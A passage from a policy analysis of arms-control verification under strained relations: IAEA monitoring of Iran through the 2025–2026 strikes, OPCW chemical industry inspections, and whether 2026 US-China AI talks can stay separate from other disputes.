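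The agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, rotors, heavy water and ore concentrate before Iran's plants were bombed, according to the UK government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA* (2025), a joint statement with France and Germany. But it still knew fairly precisely what uranium Iran had in June 2025, because basic safeguards still applied at the enrichment plants. It estimated the stockpile at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, the most sensitive material. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that material and estimated the rest from operating records. If enriched further, the 60% material would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026).

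### The strikes of June 2025 and the Cairo understanding

On June 12, 2025, the board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on June 22. The agency stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

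On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. On September 9 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo on procedures for visits to all declared facilities, which left Iran's legal obligations unchanged. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* reports that Iran would apply its new domestic approval procedures and that the two sides would review the approach to each site.

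According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, but none of the bombed ones. The undamaged facility they had not visited was a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. Iran had also not sent a written report on the uranium at the bombed facilities, which its safeguards agreement requires "without delay" and which Iran had promised again in Cairo.

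### Snapback in September 2025

Resolution 2231 contained a snapback clause, under which a party to the deal could notify the Security Council of serious non-compliance. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so Russia and China could not keep the sanctions lifted on their own. The United States had tried to use the clause in 2020, but almost all the other Council members rejected the attempt because the country had already left the deal.

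Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day period on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The Cairo understanding came 12 days later, but the three governments did not consider it enough. On September 19 a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed in the Security Council. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records the American representative's explanation that the earlier sanctions would return at the end of September 27 without further action, which they did.

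Snapback worked as designed and restored six resolutions that require Iran to suspend enrichment, but it did not restore inspectors' access. Iran calls the measures "null and void", and the agency cannot check whether enrichment has stopped. The threat of sanctions had helped produce the Cairo understanding, but once Britain, France and Germany had carried out that threat, they could not use it again. Iran declared the understanding void and, after another board resolution on November 20, notified the agency that the understanding was over. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that, by the agency's account, Iran had taken no steps to implement the understanding, although inspectors were visiting undamaged sites.

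### The war of 2026 and the position in November

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time. A June memorandum declared the war over, opened 60 days of nuclear talks and waived sanctions on Iranian oil during the talks, according to Axios' *READ* (2026). i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time* reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium was also to be diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision. On June 24 Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But fighting resumed on July 8, and the agency visited no nuclear facility in Iran between its June and September board meetings.

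On September 9 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. After finding Iran in non-compliance, the board had put off the referral at five meetings to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The referral had little practical force because Russia and China could veto new sanctions.

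By November 2026 inspectors had not seen the bombed facilities for 17 months. Their only visits since the start of the war had been to Bushehr, in June and September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency concluded it could not rule out diversion of declared nuclear material. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month.

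The agency also does not know where the fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it there. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at a tunnel entrance, but inspectors would have to visit to establish what the vehicles were doing. Early reporting under modified Code 3.1 was meant to prevent such uncertainty about new plants.

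### Do inspections help an attacker?

Iranian officials have accused the agency of passing on information that helped Israel choose its targets. Grossi has denied that the agency's reports led to the strikes, and said in June 2025 that a decision to attack was political. There is no public proof of a leak, and the attackers did not need one to find the main plants, because Natanz had been publicly known since 2002 and Fordow since 2009, and both were visible from space.

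Even if nobody leaked anything, the agency's regular reports would still have helped an attacker decide which sites mattered most. They described the centrifuges at each plant and the size and enrichment of the stockpile. The reports went to the board, where the United States has a seat, and most became public.

New inspections could reveal more about where to strike next, because they would establish what survived at the bombed plants and where all the uranium is. This is an extreme form of the transparency-security trade-off, since the states that would see the results have already attacked Iran twice. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations".

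The pattern of access fits this concern better than a concern about the inspectors' safety. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four occasions in March and April 2026, yet it let inspectors in that June. Bushehr is a power station that runs on Russian fuel, and a visit reveals little of military value. The agency had also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, without visiting the tunnels, but Iran did not take up the offer. The pattern would also fit a state hiding material for a weapon. Iran denies seeking one, and outsiders cannot determine from its refusals which motive explains them.

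Secrecy is also risky for Iran, because as long as nobody can account for the uranium, Iran's enemies can argue that they must act on their worst suspicions. Inspections could weaken that argument, but they did not prevent the first attack, even though Iran had inspectors in its enrichment plants until that day.

### The dispute over blame

Iran's second argument is that its attackers are blaming it for the consequences of their own acts. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025), Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that the agency itself had withdrawn the inspectors, that nobody had ever attacked safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material in this way, and that the damaged sites were probably contaminated and unsafe even for Iranian staff. He also objected that the United States was sponsoring resolutions against a country it had bombed. A year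 later he described this as "blaming the victim rather than the aggressor", according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

Iran's conditions have become harder to meet. In August 2026 it wanted an agreed protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By late November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had ruled out inspections under threat while the agency refused to condemn the strikes, as Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reports. Iran's mission in Vienna wanted the board to deal with the root causes first, but said this was impossible because one of the attackers was a board member, according to Voice of Vienna's *Iran Says Nuclear Inspections Cannot Return to Normal* (2026).

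The agency accepts part of this. It calls the situation unprecedented and says it is ready to take Iran's security concerns into account when arranging visits. On the first day of the strikes, Grossi reminded the board that member states had declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law. But he told Iran in February 2026 that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or nuclear safety reason keeps inspectors out.

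Iran is right that the strikes ended inspections of its enrichment plants. But the strikes do not explain the loss of the centrifuge record, which Iran caused in 2021 and 2022, or the missing written report, which does not require an inspector to enter a damaged building. The Western answer is legally strong because the safeguards agreement has no exception for war. It addresses whether inspectors can enter safely, but not what would happen to the sites after an inspection.

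### Why access became the bargaining chip

Again and again, changes in monitoring followed rewards, threats and rebukes from the other side.

| Date | Western or board action | Change in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | US sanctions stay in place | Iran ends the extra monitoring and keeps the camera recordings |
| September 2021 | Western powers prepare a rebuke, then drop it | Iran prolongs some monitoring |
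| June 2022 | The board rebukes Iran | Iran removes 27 cameras |
| August and September 2025 | European governments start snapback | Iran signs the Cairo understanding, then declares it void when sanctions return |
| November 2025 | The board demands information on the uranium | Iran formally ends the Cairo understanding |

Iran broke the enrichment limits almost two years before it reduced monitoring, but monitoring was the easiest thing to withdraw. Iran could reduce it by switching off a camera or leaving a request unanswered, while enriching more uranium meant installing and running machines. It could make these cuts one site at a time, and until 2025 it could claim that it was withdrawing only voluntary measures. Its opponents also cared a great deal about access, so even a small cut attracted attention.

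A rebuke from the board could lead Iran to restrict the agency's access, but holding back suggested that Iran could break the rules without consequences. The board tried both, and neither produced lasting access. In the statement introducing the September 2026 resolution, the four Western governments concluded that more time alone was unlikely to change Iran's behavior.

Sanctions relief can also be restored more fully than monitoring. Governments can lift sanctions again, although companies may hesitate to return. Iran can readmit inspectors and reinstall the cameras, but the agency will still have no record of the centrifuges made in the meantime. Each cut in monitoring therefore did some permanent damage, even when Iran presented it as temporary.

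## Chemical industry inspections: a routine that continued

Inspectors from an international agency, the OPCW, visit civilian chemical plants to check that they are not making new weapons. The inspectors in Iran also worked for an international agency, but the chemical plant visits have continued since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. By August 2025, inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The convention's 193 members have also destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that they declared, with the United States finishing last, in July 2023.

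### Four kinds of plant

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains sarin and other toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but also have some legitimate uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make mustard gas as well as inks and dyes. Schedule 3 chemicals have large commercial markets. One of them is phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

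Most of the sites open to inspection make none of the listed chemicals. The OPCW visits these "other" plants because their owners could convert them to make weapons. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 gives figures for each group (OPCW, 2025).

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Average inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
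| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

At the 2024 rate, one of the other plants would see inspectors about once in 32 years.

### From declaration to report

Every year, governments declare their plants' activities over the past year and, for some plants, the activities planned for the next. Plans for Schedule 1 sites are due 90 days before the year starts, and the OPCW (2025) recorded that 21 of 24 states met the deadline for 2026. The declarations contain many errors. Exporters and importers both report large shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and for 2023 their figures disagreed on 567 of 807 shipments. The OPCW responds by helping governments fix their reporting.

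The OPCW picks Schedule 3 sites and other plants at random, with lower odds for those it has already inspected. Under the convention's verification annex, no country has to accept more than three of these inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites in the two groups, up to a maximum of 20. The host gets at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for Schedule 3 sites and other plants. Inspections last up to 96 hours at Schedule 2 sites and 24 hours at the others, unless both sides agree to an extension.

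For Schedule 1 sites and many Schedule 2 sites, the government and the OPCW sign a facility agreement that sets out how inspections will work there. Under managed access rules, inspectors tour the plant, compare it with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared listed chemicals, especially those on Schedule 1. They can take samples, but did so in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024.

The team gives the host its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing. It then has ten days to draft a factual report, on which the host can comment. In 2024, inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three inspections took place at plants that were not subject to inspection and were on the list only because of declaration errors.

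### Inspections before and after the pandemic

| Year | Industry inspections | With sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 241 each year | 6 to 11 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |
| 2025 | 200 | 6 |
| 2026 (planned) | 210 | |
| 2027 (planned) | 241 | |

The pandemic cut industry inspections by two-thirds. They have since partly recovered, unlike inspections under New START. Member states set the number of inspections in the OPCW's budget, and its staff chose the plants and sent the teams, so the OPCW did not have to negotiate a restart between two rivals.

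The current limits are mostly practical. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general warned that worsening security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make that year's plan unfeasible. The OPCW is also short of money. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that late payments, including from major contributors, forced it to use up its reserve fund in October 2025. Even when full, the fund covers only about five weeks of work.

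### Russia, China and the United States

The total number of industry inspections did not drop in 2018, when Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, and it doubled in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But these totals cannot show whether inspectors kept visiting a particular country, because the OPCW can replace a missed visit in one country with a visit in another. The annual reports for 2023 and 2024 break inspections down by type of plant but not by country.

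Other sources provide fairly good evidence for China. According to its official report *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, the country had received 429 inspections by the end of 2015. Of these, 100 concerned weapons that Japan abandoned there, so at most 329 were industry inspections. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, reports that China's 500th industry inspection took place in 2024, which means it received at least 171 over those nine years. By March 2025 China had received 710 inspections of all kinds, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

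The clearest evidence that inspections continued in the United States and Russia comes from weapons sites. In its report for 2023, the OPCW (2024) counts 2,572 inspector-days at three American plants that were destroying the last of the stockpile. Russia kept destroying its weapons under OPCW supervision after annexing Crimea in 2014, and finished in 2017. Between October 2025 and March 2026, inspectors visited a former Russian weapons plant that now does civilian work. Visits to ordinary Russian factories after 2022 are harder to confirm. The OPCW's accounts of its industry inspections in 2023 and 2024 mention no refusal by Russia, and a refusal would probably have become a public dispute.

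### What broke under the same convention

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but its declaration was false. The OPCW raised 26 issues about the declaration, of which 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. From April 2021 to October 2023, Syria blocked full consultations by refusing a visa to the lead technical expert. It also kept out the team that the OPCW set up in 2018 to identify who had used chemical weapons. The team first entered the country in February 2025, after the government had fallen.

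During this dispute, the OPCW still carried out its tenth and eleventh rounds of inspections at two Syrian research sites, in December 2023 and November 2024. Inspectors had found a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites in 2018. Syria kept admitting inspectors, but six years after the finding it had still not given them the technical information they needed to resolve the issue.

The disputes with Russia began over individual poisonings. Britain blamed Russia for the attack in Salisbury on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and Russia denied it. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers, whom it accused of trying to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked near its headquarters. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison two years earlier, had been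 poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can also synthesize. Russia has circulated notes on both poisoning cases to the other OPCW members.

Members also began to settle major questions by vote instead of by consensus. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2021 they voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organization. On November 24, 2026, Russia received 46 votes and failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN. Russia's representative complained that a single political bloc now held more than a third of the seats, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported.

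The Council still decides some matters by consensus. It recommended the budget for 2026 and 2027 that way, and in July 2026 it restored Syria's rights by consensus too, as Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Russia also still turns to the inspectorate. In July 2025 it asked for technical help over what it says are Ukrainian plans to use chemical weapons. Russia and the inspectorate then spent months discussing the terms, including legal protection for the team, and in November 2026 Izvestia reported that Moscow expected the experts to come in 2027.

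### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW regularly trains for one. The rules for blocking a request do not explain this, because stopping an inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of the Council. If Russia's complaint about a bloc is accurate, that bloc could keep the Council from stopping an inspection of Russia.

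*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* argues that states do not use challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which had Russian support, but it does not explain why nobody used one in the convention's first 15 years. States also hold back because they may have to reveal what their spies know, and because an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused. The host can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is long enough to remove the small amount of poison needed for an assassination.

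Governments also have less confrontational options. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on its own territory, and Ukraine has done much the same with battlefield evidence. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to clarify reports of chemical attacks, under the convention's procedure for questions between members. These steps can establish what was used, but they do not get inspectors into the suspected country's facilities.

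The unused right may still deter some violations, but that effect can't be measured. Designers of similar regimes should not count on governments to make accusations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that in an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, without an accusation from any state.

### Why the routine survived

Routine chemical inspections may have continued partly because they involve no accusation, though New START's routine inspections involved none either, and they stopped. Guidance for British companies from DESNZ, the UK ministry that implements the convention, describes the chemical inspections as a check on declarations that builds confidence. They usually result in a correction to some paperwork, which causes a government little embarrassment.

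Inspections may also have continued because the inspectors are international staff. A Russian plant manager receives a team from The Hague instead of American officers, and a government can reject individual inspectors without ending inspections. Refusing all visits would also break a promise to every other member, so it is a poor way to retaliate against one rival. Yet Syria and Iran both obstructed international inspectors, so neutral staff are not enough on their own.

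Companies are also used to the visits. British officials consulted the chemical industry intensively before the convention took effect, and when the OPCW (2015) completed its 3,000th industry inspection, its director-general stressed the importance of the industry's cooperation. An average visit to one of the other plants takes eight inspector-days, a small burden for a plant that may not see another team for decades. Habit probably makes the system cheaper to run, but companies cannot continue the inspections if their government decides to stop them.

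Trade helps explain why states join the convention, but it is a weaker explanation for why they keep admitting inspectors. The convention bans trade in Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals with non-members, but a member that only refused an inspection would still be a member, so the ban would not apply to it. The ban also excludes Schedule 3 chemicals, which make up most of the trade in listed chemicals. Members reported transfers of about 569,000 tons of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, compared with about 9,300 tons of Schedule 2 chemicals.

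The remaining explanation, that the sites hold few military secrets, fits the evidence best. New START's inspectors went to missile bases, and inspectors in Iran were checking a program that Iran's enemies later bombed. A fertilizer or paint factory has trade secrets, which managed access can protect, but a rival would learn little there about how to win a war. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security, and inspecting these factories harms security so little that worse relations hardly change that trade-off.

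### The sceptical reading

A sceptic would say that the inspections survived because they matter little. They cover few plants each year and rarely include sampling. The poisons in the Russian cases work in tiny amounts, which a laboratory can make without an industrial plant. Governments do not have to accept routine inspections of their riot control agents, such as the CS found in Ukraine. The OPCW's director-general warned in November 2025 that new technology also allows the production of toxic chemicals that nobody verifies. Most of the breaches in dispute since 2013 were therefore outside the reach of industry inspections.

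This is largely right about why rivals have left the inspections alone, but it understates what the inspections do. A country that wanted chemical weapons for a large war would need factories, and random visits make it riskier to use declared ones. The 28 Schedule 1 sites, which include defense laboratories, also get far more attention than other sites. Inspectors at the American and Russian destruction plants were working at military sites, although both countries had already decided to give up their chemical weapons.

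### What AI data centers would share

An AI agreement could copy the parts of the routine that don't involve an accusation, such as yearly declarations and random selection. It could also use international staff, but they would be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because its staff can stay for only seven years.

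Data center operators are not yet used to foreign inspectors, but the British consultations suggest that governments can prepare an industry in advance. Few companies can make advanced chips, so trade could be a stronger incentive than in the chemical industry if access to those chips depended on admitting inspectors.

Data centers are least likely to meet the condition that seems to matter most. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors may therefore have to find out what a model can do as well as what equipment is in the building. The models are also valuable secrets, and some serve armed forces, so in this respect a leading AI data center is more like a missile base than a paint factory. Smaller commercial data centers might be more like paint factories, but inspecting only those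 would raise the sceptic's objection again.

Rules for inspecting AI compute would also become outdated faster. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Each revision of the rules would give a dissatisfied government a chance to renegotiate the terms of access.

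## Tying verification to wider disputes or keeping it separate

Chemical industry inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention continued while its members quarreled over poisonings, Syria and Ukraine. By contrast, Russia refused in 2023 to return to New START unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. States partly choose how far a dispute spreads. They can make cooperation on one matter depend on conduct in another, which is called linkage, or keep cooperating on that matter despite disputes elsewhere, which is called compartmentalization.

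### Leverage and its price

The usual argument for linkage is that it gives leverage, because a rival that wants an arms agreement badly enough may behave better elsewhere to get it. Supporters also argue that carrying on as normal with a state that has just invaded its neighbor lowers the penalty for aggression, and that a government that breaks its promises about borders may also break its promises about warheads.

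Supporters of compartmentalization reply that inspections are most useful when relations are worst, because each side is then most likely to misread the other. A government that stops inspections to punish a rival also loses information about what that rival is doing. They add that the threat to stop works only if the rival needs the agreement more, and two nuclear powers often need it about equally.

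Linkage can also hold a weak agreement together, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state that breaks an agreement gains immediately but loses the agreement's future benefits.

| | Gain from cheating | Future value at first | Future value after a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agreement | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Trade agreement | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Both, if they stand or fall together | 8 | 10 | 7 |

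In a simple example, a state gains 6 by breaking an inspection agreement and 4 by keeping it, and gains 2 by breaking a trade agreement and 6 by keeping it. On its own, the inspection agreement fails from the start. If breaking either agreement ends both, the state keeps both, because keeping them is worth 10 and breaking them is worth 8. But if a quarrel lowers the value of keeping the inspection agreement to 1, keeping both is worth only 7, so the state breaks both, including the trade agreement, which would have survived alone.

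Research supports parts of this. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement in European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Schmidt's study of treaty exits found that damage spread from one area to another. Neither study compares linked and separate inspection agreements between rivals, so they don't show which kind lasts longer.

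### The Cold War record

In August 1968 President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce nuclear arms talks when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and he called the announcement off. The talks opened 15 months later, with Soviet troops still in Czechoslovakia. Under their policy of linkage, Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had delayed the talks in the hope of Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, but they got little. The Soviets could also keep arms control separate from other disputes when it suited them. In May 1972, two weeks before a summit in Moscow, the United States mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, which Soviet ships were using. The Soviets held the summit anyway and signed SALT I.

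Linkage did work over Berlin. West Germany refused to ratify its 1970 treaty with Moscow, which accepted the postwar borders, until the four occupying powers had settled the rules for access to West Berlin. They signed that settlement in 1971. Moscow badly wanted the treaty and had to make only a modest concession in the same region to get it.

Jimmy Carter linked arms control to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty he had signed the previous June. The Senate never voted, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. Both governments still said they would respect the treaty's limits, and broadly did so until the United States abandoned them in 1986. Carter had probably lost the votes for ratification before the invasion, so he may have given up less than it seemed by asking for the delay.

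At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to cut intermediate-range missiles only if Ronald Reagan accepted restrictions on his planned missile defenses. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987, which allowed the two men to sign the missile treaty that December. These few episodes suggest that linkage can win a limited concession on a related issue but does not make a great power end a war.

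### The halts of 2022 and 2024

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States paused the two countries' strategic stability dialogue, which had begun the year before and was preparing for what would follow New START. Washington did not pause the treaty itself. In September it added a narrower condition, that inspections had to resume before negotiations on a successor could take place, according to Bugos (2022) in *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

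Russia increasingly tied arms control to the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reported that in mid-November 2022 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was still willing to meet if the talks covered only strategic stability. By early December, Lavrov said the two sides could not discuss strategic stability while ignoring Ukraine. On February 1, 2023, the Russian ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, ruled out any progress until the United States reconsidered what he called its policy of inflicting "strategic defeat" on Russia. Antonov promised that Russia would keep exchanging data, but Putin announced the treaty's suspension three weeks later.

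Neither government got what it wanted from the other. Washington gave up a forum for discussing what would replace New START, although wartime talks might have failed anyway. Moscow's condition would have required the United States to abandon a country under attack in exchange for inspections that American officials considered useful but not vital.

China linked arms control to Taiwan in July 2024, when it announced that it was putting off a second round of nuclear talks with the United States, citing continued US arms sales to the island. The first round had taken place the previous November. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's lead. The two countries had no nuclear agreement, so the decision did not halt any inspections. But the same grievance is likely to come up again, because a 1979 US law commits the government to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan.

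Beijing did not apply its condition to all talks with Washington. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In late August, six weeks after halting the nuclear talks, China announced a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

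The Geneva channel then ended for a different reason. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and an acting special envoy at the State Department had led the American side, and the envoy's position disappeared too.

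### The AI talks of 2026, from Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). By that reasoning, the United States could become less interested in talking if its lead shrinks. China confirmed on May 19 that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

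Trade tensions grew over the summer, but the preparations continued. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation in September. At the end of July, a source familiar with the trade talks said that China's "continued escalations will have consequences", according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

The delegations met on September 20 at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent suggested the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent described this as a means of communication, nothing like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had sought to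 reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

That exclusion separated the AI talks from one dispute but not from trade in general. Bessent and Greer were meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, and both delegations were also discussing tariffs. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI alongside trade and investment and did not mention the alert proposal.

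Xi's state visit to Washington followed on September 23–25. Each government then published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
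| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text did not. The White House also did not explain what would count as an incident. This matters more than the difference in names, because either government could keep quiet about an accident and say that it fell outside the agreement.

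The two governments also disagreed about what the dialogue was for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not drift toward "global governance". Two days after the texts appeared, Xinhua reported, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI and presented the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship with Washington. China had seen the 2024 dialogue similarly. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that dialogue as a "cooperation pillar" for Beijing but, for Washington, a specialized channel for managing risk. A government that values talks as a sign of good relations also has a reason to cancel them when it wants to show displeasure.

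### From Washington to Shenzhen

On October 8, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman was asked when the dialogue would first meet and referred the question to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

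Several disputes escalated just before the two presidents met again. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On November 16, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said that contacts about the summit were continuing, China News Service reported. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions the same day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

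Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement between the presidents, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

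Both September texts call the November session the "next" exchange, which suggests the governments counted the Manhattan talks as the first. If so, the first exchange led within a week to an agreement to create an incident channel. By early December there was no public account of a formal November session or of an alert sent through the channel. The Shenzhen meeting may have replaced that session.

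So far, the talks have continued despite new chip restrictions, a rival supply-chain pact and a spy scandal. This is some evidence that the two governments can keep AI safety separate from their other disputes, but doing so has required little of them, since neither has admitted an inspector or declared any chips. Relations between the presidents were also unusually warm throughout, so the separation has not yet faced a crisis like those of 2022 and 2024.

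### Disputes that could spread

In July, Asia Times expected AI risk and intellectual property protection to top the agenda for September. Disputes over at least four other issues could affect an AI agreement: intellectual property, chips, tariffs and Taiwan.

| Dispute | Position in late 2026 | How it could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "avoid major disruptions" | China could halt AI talks after an arms sale, as it halted nuclear talks in 2024 |
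| Chip controls | The United States tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting | China could refuse to declare its chips to the country restricting them |
| Model copying | US officials accuse Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones | Washington could refuse any exchange that might reveal more about its models |
| Tariffs and rare earths | The trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 | The same officials handle trade and AI, so a breakdown could end both talks |

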